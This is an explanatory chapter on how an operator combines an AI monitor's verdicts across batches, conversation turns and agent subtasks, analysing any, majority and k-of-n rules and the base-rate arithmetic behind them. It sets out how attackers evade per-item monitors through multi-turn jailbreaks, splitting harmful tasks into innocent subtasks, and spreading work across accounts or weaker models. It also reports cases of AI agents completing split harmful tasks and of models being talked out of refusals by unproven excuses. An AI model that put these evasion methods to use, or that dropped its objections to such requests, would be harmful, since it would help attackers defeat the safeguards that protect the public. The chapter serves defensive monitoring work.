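# Combining a monitor's verdicts across batches, conversation turns and agent subtasks

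## From many verdicts to one decision

An AI monitor is a classifier or language model that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and judges whether they are harmful. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use monitors to catch people seeking help with weapons or fraud, and to catch agents doing things nobody asked for. Most monitors read small pieces, such as a message, a record in a file or a tool call (an agent's request to another program, for instance to send an email). But the operator has to decide whether to end a conversation, halt an agent's run or ban an account, and each of these decisions can involve dozens or thousands of the monitor's judgements. The operator needs a rule for combining them, and a bad rule can lead to wrong decisions even when the monitor is good.

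### The chain from item to action

An item is the smallest piece that a monitor judges by itself. The monitor gives each item a score for how suspicious it looks, and a threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no verdict. A decision unit is the larger thing that the operator acts on, and an aggregation rule combines the verdicts on all its items into one decision. Some rules combine the raw scores instead. The decision triggers an action such as a refusal or a human review.

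Suppose a company has bought a batch of 200 written examples to train a model on, and it worries that somebody has planted bad ones. The monitor scores each example from 0 to 1 and flags the three that score above the threshold of 0.8. The company sends the batch back if its rule is to reject any batch with a flagged example, but if the rule requires five flagged examples, it trains on all 200, including the three suspicious ones.

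In a conversation the items come in order. Say a user sends six messages and the monitor scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. With the same threshold, only the fifth message gets a yes. A rule that acts on any yes ends the conversation after that message. Averaging the same six scores gives 0.3, so a rule that uses the average lets the conversation continue.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent run in which a user has split a phishing scheme into innocent-looking requests. The agent drafts the phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and commits to mailing the stolen data to the attacker at message 67. The paper's monitors score messages from 1 to 10, and the first score to reach the threshold blocks the run. Timing matters because a flag at message 71, though correct, comes too late to stop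 the data from leaving at message 68.

Chains in real use have more stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes, a probe, which is a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and needs very little compute, produces a score at every token (roughly, every word). A running average smooths these scores so that one spike does not stop a harmless answer. If the smoothed score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier that uses more compute, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether the exchange is flagged. One flag at any point blocks the rest of the answer. Over a month of live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of queries and the whole system flagged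 0.05%.

### Error rates, and what they are rates of

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and unlike the other two it depends on how common harm is. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Among 100,000 interactions with 1,000 attacks, it stops 900 attacks and interrupts 990 harmless interactions, so its precision is 47.6%. If only 100 of the 100,000 interactions are attacks, it stops 90 and interrupts 999 harmless interactions, and precision falls to about 8%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, includes estimates of precision at harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because precision on its balanced test sets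 would be misleadingly high.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC does not depend on a threshold or on the base rate (how common harm is), so it is convenient for comparing monitors but a rather poor guide to what an operator should expect. Operators often need a false positive rate below 1%, and a monitor that does well overall can do badly at that rate. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), letting safety classifiers reason before they answered raised their overall accuracy, but at a 1% false positive rate it cut one classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%.

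All of these rates need a stated unit. A false positive rate per turn differs from one per conversation, and the aggregation rule connects them. In the real chats behind *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), at least one detector fired, rightly or wrongly, on 4.96% of user turns and 6.82% of conversations. The gap can be much wider. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) covers monitors that look for errors in another model's reasoning, and in one set-up a single flagged step flags the whole chain of reasoning. The false positive rate per chain then ran from about 3% for Fable 5 to 82% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is too high for gating a live process.

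Authors also make mistakes with denominators. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were on safe runs, and calls this a high false positive rate. But a false positive rate is the share of safe runs that set off an alarm, whereas these figures mean that run-level precision was between 42% and 61%. Precision is probably even lower in ordinary use because, as Pramod and colleagues note, misuse is far more common in misuse benchmarks than in the world.

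### One hostile conversation in 10,000

Suppose that a service handles a million conversations and one in 10,000 is hostile, so 100 are hostile and 999,900 are harmless. Suppose also, generously, that the system catches all 100. The table compares three conversation-level false positive rates. The first, 18%, results from a 1% false positive rate per turn over twenty turns if any flagged turn flags the conversation.

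| False positive rate per conversation | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 179,982 | 100 | 0.06% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 6,000 hours for the first row and 340 for the second. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 18% to 1% therefore makes the review feasible, though still expensive. Even at 1%, there are about 100 false alarms for every real one, and better recall cannot improve that ratio because recall in this example is already perfect.

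Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same arithmetic for a hypothetical small computer network that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Because a security officer responds to alarms about intrusions rather than individual records, Axelsson grouped the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each before counting daily false alarms. Axelsson expected that an officer who kept getting false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even on days when there was time to check every one, and worried about this more than about the hours spent checking alarms.

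### Many judges on one item, one judge on many items

One way to combine several yes-or-no verdicts into one decision is to take a majority vote. The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it for a group facing a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the (odd-numbered) group and approaches 1. For example, the majority of three such voters who are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time, because independent errors tend to be outvoted.

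How far to trust a particular majority depends on its margin. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), each adviser is right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q = 1 - p$, and a majority that wins by $d$ votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + (q/p)^d}.$$

With fourteen advisers and $p = 0.7$, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% after an 8–6 split.

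Monitors can make honest use of this. Pramod and colleagues had most of their models score the same message five times and took the mean, which smooths out the randomness in a language model's answers. It does nothing about mistakes that the model makes every time. Bringing in other models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 items on how one sentence bears on another (whether it follows, for example). The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and the number of independent votes that the panel was worth comes out as

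$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never make the panel worth more than about 2.6 independent votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a general version of that limit. The task was language inference, so the exact figures may not carry over to harm detection. Using a different kind of judge does seem to help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate language-model classifier were more independent than those of two such classifiers, and the mixed pair stopped more attacks.

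An attacker also undermines the other assumption, that judges are right more often than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that generally competent people can be wrong more often than right on misleading cases. Attackers look for such cases. If each of three independent judges is right 40% of the time on a well-disguised request, their majority is right only 35% of the time, and a larger panel is right even less often.

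All of this concerns judges who answer the same question, but a monitor's verdicts on twenty turns answer twenty different questions. If twenty independent jurors, each right 70% of the time, split 19–1 for "harmless" on a single message, even prior odds become about four million to one that the message is harmless. The same split across the turns of a conversation means only that the monitor objects to one turn and not to the other nineteen. A majority rule would pass this conversation even if the monitor never made a mistake, because it would treat nineteen harmless turns as evidence that the twentieth is harmless, which they are not.

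Earlier turns can change what the twentieth turn means, and among honest users a long clean history might be some evidence that the twentieth turn is harmless. But in a hostile conversation the attacker also wrote the earlier turns and could easily have made them harmless.

### Three patterns of harm

What a rule should do with twenty verdicts depends on how the harm lies across the items.

The simplest pattern is one plainly harmful item. For example, a user makes small talk in nineteen of twenty turns and asks outright for something forbidden in the remaining one. All the evidence is in one score, so the rule for combining scores only has to preserve it, which averaging and majority voting fail to do.

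Harm can also show up as many mildly suspicious items. Suppose harmless turns usually score about 0.1 and a conversation contains twenty turns at 0.4. A monitor with a threshold of 0.8 returns "no" for all twenty, although twenty such scores in a row would be very unusual in ordinary traffic. Applying the threshold to each turn discards that evidence. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses the term "conversational risk accumulation" for sessions that drift into unsafe territory while every turn stays under the threshold. The term also covers conversations whose turns are each acceptable and cause harm only in combination. These are better treated as a separate case, because their scores may contain no evidence to add up.

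That leaves items that are each harmless but add up to something harmful. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, define it for agents that pass pieces of work to one another. Let $x_1, \ldots, x_K$ be the pieces, $v(x_i)$ what the monitor sees of each, $C$ the object that the pieces form together, and $h$ a function equal to 1 for harmful things and 0 for harmless ones. The pattern is then

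$$h(v(x_i)) = 0 \text{ for every } i, \qquad h(C(x_1, \ldots, x_K)) = 1.$$

A monitor can judge every piece of an attack correctly and still miss the attack. The pieces might differ slightly from normal traffic, so Hu and Wang bound how much this difference can help. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference that any test on a single piece can achieve between its probability of flagging an attack piece and its probability of flagging a normal one. Then no monitor that sees one piece at a time can have a recall more than $\varepsilon$ above its false positive rate. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the false positive rate is 1%, the monitor flags at most 3% of the attack's pieces. The bound does not apply to a monitor that sees the pieces together.

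Real attacks often fall between these last two patterns. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, split forbidden questions into innocent-looking requests, a tactic documented in AI companies' misuse reports. Llama Guard 3, an open monitor from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60 on the split requests and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. Training on examples of the same attacks raised these to 0.76 and 0.89. The split requests therefore carried some detectable signs of misuse, but much weaker ones than undivided attacks.

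The pattern also depends on which items the monitor reads. In the phishing run that Pramod and colleagues describe, each of the user's requests looks innocent on its own, but the agent's message committing to send the phishing email is plainly harmful. Across their benchmark, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message still separated split-up attacks from harmless runs with an AUC of 0.90.

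## How harm is spread over harmless-looking pieces

An attacker who expects a monitor to judge small pieces can spread an attack over the turns of a conversation, split a harmful task into subtasks, or divide the work among many sessions and accounts, and each method leaves different evidence.

### What each kind of attack leaves in the log

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker wants the model to produce something it would refuse if asked plainly. The crude method is to keep asking, with new wording or a new excuse each time, until an attempt succeeds. This fills the conversation with plainly harmful items, most of which the model refuses. Gradual escalation starts with innocent exchanges and moves towards the target in small steps, so that the model's earlier answers make the next step seem normal. It produces a run of mildly suspicious items with a plainly harmful one at the end. Glukhov,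 Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* that multi-turn jailbreaks still depend on the model producing problematic output, which an output filter can try to catch.

In a decomposition attack, the model never produces the forbidden output. The attacker asks for pieces that are each acceptable and combines the answers elsewhere. In the purest case every item is harmless, though real attempts can leave faint traces, as Brown and colleagues' split requests did.

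Spreading the work over sessions or accounts puts fewer items in each decision unit without changing the items themselves. Twenty refused requests stand out in one conversation, but spread over twenty accounts they look like twenty people who each asked one bad question. This method makes the attack's existing pattern of harm harder to see in every unit and adds no pattern of its own. An attacker can combine it with either of the other methods.

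### Why a limit on each answer does not limit the total

Suppose a dangerous fact is one of 1,024 candidates. A model refuses to name it but will answer any yes-or-no question that rules out half of the remaining candidates. No single answer reveals the fact, but ten together do, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The operator has limited what an attacker learns from each question but not how many questions the attacker can ask.

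Glukhov and colleagues built a measure for this. Let $q$ be the question that the attacker really wants answered, $a^*$ its dangerous answer, and $h$ everything that the attacker has collected from the model. The "impermissible information leakage" compares the attacker's belief in $a^*$ before and after:

$$\text{IIL} = p(a^* \mid h, q)\,\log \frac{p(a^* \mid h, q)}{p(a^* \mid q)}.$$

The logarithm measures how many times stronger the attacker's belief has become, and the factor in front weights this by how confident the attacker ends up. Going from 10% to 90% and going from 0.1% to 0.9% both multiply the belief by nine. With base-2 logarithms, the leakage is 2.85 bits in the first case and only 0.03 in the second, which seems right because the second attacker still knows almost nothing.

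To judge a defence, the paper averages this quantity over the answers that the model might give, adds it up over all the dangerous answers to $q$, and takes the worst case over the attacker's possible questions and prior beliefs. Suppose that a defence keeps the worst case for a single answer below $\varepsilon$. For $k$ answers the paper's composition theorem guarantees only

$$\text{total leakage} \le k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j,$$

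where $D_j$ captures how far the $j$-th exchange depends on the earlier ones, given the attacker's prior beliefs. The $D_j$ are zero if, for example, every answer follows from a single true fact by a fixed rule. The bound then grows in proportion to the number of questions.

In the example with 1,024 candidates, an attacker who starts from nothing and asks one question gains only about 0.002 bits. But in the worst case, the attacker is down to two candidates and gains a full bit from one more answer. So $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bound for ten answers is 10 bits, which is how much ten answers do leak. An operator who looked only at the first question would badly underestimate the risk.

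The theorem assumes that the defence cannot adapt to the attacker's earlier questions, because the attacker can put each one in a separate conversation. A monitor that reads one item at a time cannot adapt to earlier items either. Even when the $D_j$ are zero, an operator who wants to guarantee that total leakage stays below some budget must limit the leakage from each answer to that budget divided by $k$, and the operator has little control over $k$ if new accounts are easy to get.

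Holding every answer to a very small $\varepsilon$ also hurts honest users. The paper proves that an honest user can learn at most $\varepsilon$ plus two other quantities from one answer. The first is how uncertain someone who already knew the dangerous answer would still be about the answer to the user's question. The second is how much the response raises an attacker's confidence in a permissible answer. A doctor asking how a poison acts may want largely the same facts as a poisoner, so both quantities can be small, and the doctor then learns little under a strict limit.

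These theorems would be hard to apply in a running service because the operator would need to know what attackers already believe and, by the paper's own account, checking combinations of questions quickly becomes intractable. They are still a good reason to give a monitor memory. A monitor with a record of what a user has already received can limit the total directly and answer a first question more freely, whereas a monitor without memory has to treat every question as if the user might already have asked many others.

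Glukhov and colleagues also tried the attack, using small open models to question much larger ones. The small models had to answer 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, all of which a safety filter had flagged in their direct form. Although filters screened both the subquestions and the responses, the small models became more confident of the correct answers. They gained more from decomposition than from PAIR, an automated jailbreaking method, and triggered the filters less often. The experiment shows that useful information gets past filters in pieces, but it doesn't measure how much harm that information would enable. Experts had not considered the questions explicitly dangerous, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from carrying out an attack.

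### When the harmful piece goes elsewhere

An attacker can send subtasks to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), studied an attacker with access to a frontier model that refuses malicious work and a weaker model that does not. The attacker gives the frontier model the subtasks that are difficult but innocent, and the weak model the ones that are malicious but easy. In some tests a person chose the split. In others the weak model came up with related innocent tasks, had the frontier model solve them, and used the solutions to help with the original task. The combinations produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and explicit images at much higher rates than either model alone, sometimes ten times as high.

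The frontier model produced nothing malicious in the process. This limits every rule in the following chapters, because a rule can combine only the items the operator has. If the one malicious step took place on the attacker's own computer, even a perfect monitor may find only ordinary help with ordinary problems in the operator's logs.

### How agents handle a split task

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built the DecompBench benchmark to measure how decomposition affects AI agents. They began with a catalogue of 335 neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 attack templates by hand. Each template is a graph whose nodes are steps and whose arrows show which steps need the results of others. They filled the nodes with actions from the catalogue, discarded implausible or duplicate graphs, and added concrete names and files.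 This produced 253 harmful tasks, including data theft, invoice fraud and falsifying audit logs.

Inserting a row into a database is innocent, but a safety filter readily refuses an instruction to insert a backdated row into an audit log. So a language model rewrote each task as three to nine subtasks (six on average), separating the operation from the details that make it harmful. The agents received the subtasks one at a time, with the conversation history wiped in between, as if each came from a different account. Only the files and databases persisted between subtasks.

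The seven agents included GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5. In the table, a split task counts as refused if the agent refused any of its subtasks, and a task counts as completed only if every required change took place.

| Agents | Refused whole | Refused split | Completed whole | Completed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the seven | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

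Most of the split tasks that failed did so because the agent made a mistake. Refusals caused between 2.8% and 32.1% of these failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer attacks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. An attacker still needs a capable agent, since a small Llama model with its refusals removed accepted every whole task but completed none.

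Three monitors, including a newer version of Llama Guard, judged the subtasks in isolation and passed between 96.5% and 97.3% of them. If a monitor flags 3% of subtasks and the flags fall independently, about one in six six-part attacks contains a flagged subtask. Those flags would help detect attacks if the monitor flagged far fewer than 3% of ordinary requests, but not if it flagged just as many. DecompBench contains only harmful tasks, so it doesn't show how often a monitor flags ordinary requests.

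It also leaves defences to later work. No monitor received all six subtasks together or kept a memory of earlier ones, so the results show only how badly monitors do when they judge each subtask alone. The tasks are all in English, nearly half of them concern audit tampering or financial crime, and real attackers may split their work differently. In the paper's design, the subtasks of an attack act on the same files and databases, so a monitor attached to those systems could perhaps connect the subtasks even when they come from different accounts.

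### Cases from real misuse

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's software used Claude to divide attacks into technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking credentials, and handed these to other instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a handful of intrusions succeeded.

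Anthropic writes that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. It does not say which signal led to detection or how long the attack had been running by then, but at its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Such evidence comes from the campaign as a whole, so a monitor that judges the content of one task at a time cannot use it.

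Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, adds cases in which splitting worked at least sometimes. An Iranian actor used free accounts in 16 organisations to build phishing pages and spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor later split the work into innocent-looking web development tasks across smaller sessions. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets divided its work so that no single session revealed the full intent, and the safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. A Russian buyer asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic calls these requests individually mundane, but together they formed a scheme to evade European export controls.

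An account does not always correspond to one person. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to mass-produce invented news with a program named "fake_news_3.py". Little about those requests looked harmless, and the person rotated accounts to evade the platform's limits and detection. Several people can also share one account. A reseller used one account as a relay, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign on stolen access keys, so the malicious traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. In such cases, an operator who treats an account as a person will mix one person's attack with other people's ordinary work, which dilutes the attack without any extra effort by the attacker.

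Anthropic caught all of these operations and thought them notable enough to publish, so they cannot show how often splitting succeeds. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected prompt logs that AI coding tools had left on attackers' machines. Its report, *Keep going bro you've got this* (2026), found that dividing risky work across sessions and files was an effective way around the models' protections. The clearest example was Hephaestus, an attack framework with more than a dozen narrowly specialised agents and 15 numbered playbooks. No agent had the whole objective, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected to any of the work.

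The logs come from attackers who carelessly left them where others could find them, and Talos does not count how many used each method. But many apparently didn't need anything as elaborate as Hephaestus. Claiming to own the target was one of the most common tricks, and it often worked. After a commercial model refused to help, one attacker switched to an uncensored model that did the job, much as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Better aggregation would not have helped much when the model or monitor accepted a bad excuse for a request that was suspicious by itself.

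### Repeated asking or clever escalation

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang et al., 2025) argues that multi-turn jailbreaks do about as well as repeated single-turn attempts, once the comparison accounts for what an attacker learns from refusals. Reports of multi-turn jailbreaks tend to suggest instead that a skilled attacker leads the model astray step by step.

Repetition alone can produce a high success rate. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, then at least one of twenty attempts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. An experimenter who compares a twenty-turn conversation with one direct request may therefore attribute to persuasion a success that came from repeated attempts. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts. If escalation matters, the last request should also succeed much more often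 after the preceding turns than without them.

The real cases mostly involve people who persist and change their excuse. According to Anthropic, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it gave the same user guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. In one of the logs that Talos read, a model described a bulk-mailing plan as close to phishing, then withdrew the objection when the sender claimed, without proof, that the recipients were his own users. In another log, which looks more like escalation, the attacker asked for help with stress-testing a home network, and the model had already supplied the basic tools for flooding other people's systems with traffic by the time it began to object. These cases fit persistence somewhat better than subtlety, but nobody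 has replayed the final requests without the earlier turns to test whether those turns mattered.

Counting flags can help against repeated attempts, because each attempt is suspicious on its own and an attacker who needs many gives the monitor many chances to flag one. Suppose the monitor flags half of all attempts by the attacker with a 5% success rate, whether or not they succeed. If the operator ends the conversation at the third flag, the attacker gets six attempts on average, and the chance of success drops from 64% to about 26%. The attacker can get around this by starting a new conversation after every refusal, so the operator has to count flags per account. The 29 accounts in Bangladesh suggest that even this may not be enough.

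Counting flags does worse against gradual escalation. The early turns raise few flags or none, and the total may still be zero when the model gives the forbidden answer. The operator would then do better to act on the one flagged output than to wait for a third flag. A well-made decomposition attack may raise no flags at all, in which case changing the number the rule requires would not help.

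## Any, all, majority and k-of-n rules

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to count the flags and compare the count with a fixed number. A k-of-n rule flags a unit of $n$ items if the monitor flags at least $k$ of them. The any rule requires one flag, the all rule requires $n$, and a majority rule on twenty items requires eleven. These rules count every flag equally, although an operator could instead weight verdicts by their reliability.

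The any rule blocks a batch if the monitor flags at least one record, while the all rule blocks it only if the monitor flags every record. The two are easy to confuse because the any rule can also be stated as "allow the batch only if all records pass." An operator who requires all checks to pass is therefore using the any rule and gets its false positives.

### Twenty items and a 1% error rate

Suppose that the monitor wrongly flags each harmless item with probability $f$, independently of the others. A harmless unit gets past the any rule only if all $n$ items pass, which happens with probability $(1-f)^n$. The unit-level false positive rates are therefore

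$$\text{any: } 1-(1-f)^n, \qquad \text{all: } f^n, \qquad \text{at least } k\text{: } \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} f^j (1-f)^{n-j}.$$

The last formula adds the probabilities of exactly $k$ flags, exactly $k+1$ flags and so on. If every piece of an attack has the same chance of being flagged, replacing $f$ with that chance gives the recall on the attack.

The table applies this to units of twenty items with $f = 1\%$. One attack has a single plainly harmful item among nineteen harmless ones, and the monitor flags the harmful item 70% of the time. The other consists of twenty disguised pieces, and the monitor flags each 10% of the time.

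| Flags needed | Harmless units flagged | Recall, one plainly harmful item | Recall, twenty disguised pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any) | 18.2% | 75% | 88% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 13% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 32% |
| 11 (majority) | negligible | negligible | negligible |
| 20 (all) | negligible | negligible | negligible |

Requiring a second flag removes about ten in eleven false alarms. It also cuts recall on the single harmful item to 13%, because that item can supply only one flag and the other has to come from a mistake about a harmless item. The rule works much better against the disguised pieces, where recall falls only from 88% to 61%.

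The majority rule has almost no false positives because it almost never flags anything. Even the attack with twenty disguised pieces gets the required eleven flags less than one time in a million.

If the attacker disguises the pieces so well that the monitor flags them only 1% of the time, no choice of $k$ helps, because the number of flags has the same distribution for attacks as for harmless units. Every rule then detects attacks only at its own false positive rate, which is 18.2% for one flag, 1.7% for two and 0.1% for three. Hu and Wang extend their bound on single pieces to the any rule without assuming independence. Recall is at most $n(f + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is again the largest detectable difference between attack pieces and harmless ones. With $f = 0.05\%$, $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and twenty pieces, the bound is 3%.

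### What it costs to make the any rule affordable

To bring the any rule's false positive rate down to 1% on twenty items, the operator needs $f = 1 - 0.99^{1/20}$, or about 0.05%. The threshold must then let 1,999 of every 2,000 harmless items through. (Dividing the target by the number of items, a standard correction for multiple testing, gives nearly the same answer.)

A stricter threshold also misses more harmful items, and the number depends on how much the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap. For example, if the scores of each kind of item follow a bell curve of the same width, a monitor that catches 70% of plainly harmful items while flagging 1% of harmless ones catches only 33% when it flags 0.05%. The share of disguised pieces it catches falls from 10% to 1.2%. Rules that require more flags can use a looser threshold. The next table uses the threshold at which each rule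 flags 1% of harmless units.

| Flags needed | Item false positive rate allowed | Recall, one plainly harmful item | Recall, twenty disguised pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 34% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 9% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6% | 68% |

At equal false positive rates, the any rule performs best against the single harmful item but far worse than the best rule against the disguised pieces. It looked best against both attacks in the first table in large part because its false positive rate was 18.2%. An operator who expects both attacks could run two rules side by side, one that acts on a single very high score and one that counts moderately suspicious items, and split the false positive budget between them.

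Real monitors can lose even more at strict thresholds. One of Hu and Wang's monitors, trained only on harmless traffic and given the pieces together, had an AUC of 0.874. It caught 36% of attacks at a 10% false positive rate, 25% at 5% and only 6% at 1%.

Under the any rule, even the strictest threshold can flag too many harmless runs. Pramod and colleagues apply the rule to agent runs and allow it to stop at most 10% of the harmless ones. Within that limit, a monitor that read each agent message separately caught 78% of the split-up attacks. The benchmark also covers prompt injection, where an outsider hides an instruction to the agent in an email or other tool result. In that part of the benchmark, one monitor that read the whole conversation flagged at least 63% of harmless runs at every threshold, and another flagged at least 86%. Scores stopped at 10, so the operator could not raise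 the threshold further.

The any rule can fail to improve recall, even though it gives the monitor many chances to flag a problem. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, monitors that judged a chain of reasoning step by step missed 42.2% of the flawed chains on average, compared with 38.3% when they read the whole chain at once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged roughly 90% of the flawed chains but also about 82% of the sound ones, so its flag carried little information. The any rule is probably not the only cause of these results, because the step-by-step monitors also judged each step without seeing the later ones.

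### When errors come together

So far the monitor's mistakes have been independent, which is rarely true of one person's messages. Without that assumption, the item rates determine the any rule's false positive rate only within bounds. If the monitor wrongly flags item $i$ with probability $f_i$, then

$$\max_i f_i \;\le\; \text{FPR}_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i f_i\Big).$$

If a unit has twenty items, each with a 1% false positive rate, the any rule falsely flags between 1% and 20% of units. The rate is 1% if false flags always arrive together, so that one unit in a hundred gets twenty and the rest get none, and 20% if no unit ever gets more than one. If the false flags are independent, the rate is 18.2%, which is close to the worst case.

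For rules that require several flags, assuming independence can instead understate the false-positive rate. A harmless unit gets 0.2 false flags on average, so at most $0.2/k$ of harmless units can have $k$ or more. For three flags this upper bound is 6.7%, so the true rate could be up to 67 times the 0.1% calculated under independence.

A monitor's errors are likely to cluster because a person's messages tend to share a subject, a vocabulary and a language, any of which can mislead the monitor. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that phrases such as "bomb" or "Nazi party" set off safety filters in harmless historical and medical discussions. A student writing about the Second World War will use such words turn after turn. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, mentions filters that over-trigger on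 German, which would put a German speaker's whole conversation at higher risk of false flags.

The same happens with agents. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a monitor to check an agent's tool calls. In its manual review of 307 false positives, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. An agent that needs such a tool for its job may well call it twenty times in a run, and the monitor can make the same mistake each time.

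The user's expertise may matter most. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set written by specialists. Suppose 3% of users are specialists, and the monitor flags 26% of their harmless turns but only 0.23% of everyone else's. The average over all turns is still 1%, but the rates for twenty-turn conversations change a lot.

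| Flags needed | Harmless conversations flagged, independent errors | Harmless conversations flagged, errors concentrated on specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.8% |

Raising the threshold from two flags to three now removes almost no false alarms, because nearly all the remaining ones involve specialists, and 92% of specialists' conversations reach three flags. The overall false-alarm rate of 2.8% looks tolerable to the operator, but the service is practically unusable for chemists. A rule that bans accounts only after several flags would still ban mostly chemists.

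Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, measured this kind of clustering on 1.25 million news comments that human raters had labelled for toxicity. When a comment and its reply were both harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.83 times as likely to flag the reply if it had flagged the comment. The ratio was 1.75 to 4.01 for conventional classifiers and 1.43 for a single human rater. The human figure suggests that some of the clustering occurs because borderline comments tend to appear near one another.

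Part of it comes from the monitors. Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments without the word "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more. For a human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic worsened the resulting bias towards flagging deeper replies. In a set of chatbot dialogues, however, a "you" did not raise Haiku's false positive rate, so the exact ratios may not carry over to chatbots. Comments and replies also usually have different authors, and one person's messages could well be more alike.

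A plan by Apple shows how much can depend on false matches being independent. In 2021 the company intended to compare photos uploaded to iCloud with fingerprints of known child abuse images, though it later dropped the idea. According to its security review (Apple, 2021), an account would come to Apple's attention only after about 30 matches. A test on 100 million harmless photos had produced three false matches. Apple assumed a far higher rate of one in a million and still aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

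If false matches are independent, a threshold of 30 matches is extremely cautious. A library of five million harmless photos would contain five false matches on average, and the probability of 30 or more is about 3 in 100 trillion. But Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters*, a critique of Apple's figures, objects that the matcher may not treat all kinds of images alike and that outsiders knew almost nothing about the test photos. Someone who took 30 nearly identical pictures of one scene might reach the threshold through a single unlucky resemblance, so raising the threshold would do little to prevent that kind of error.

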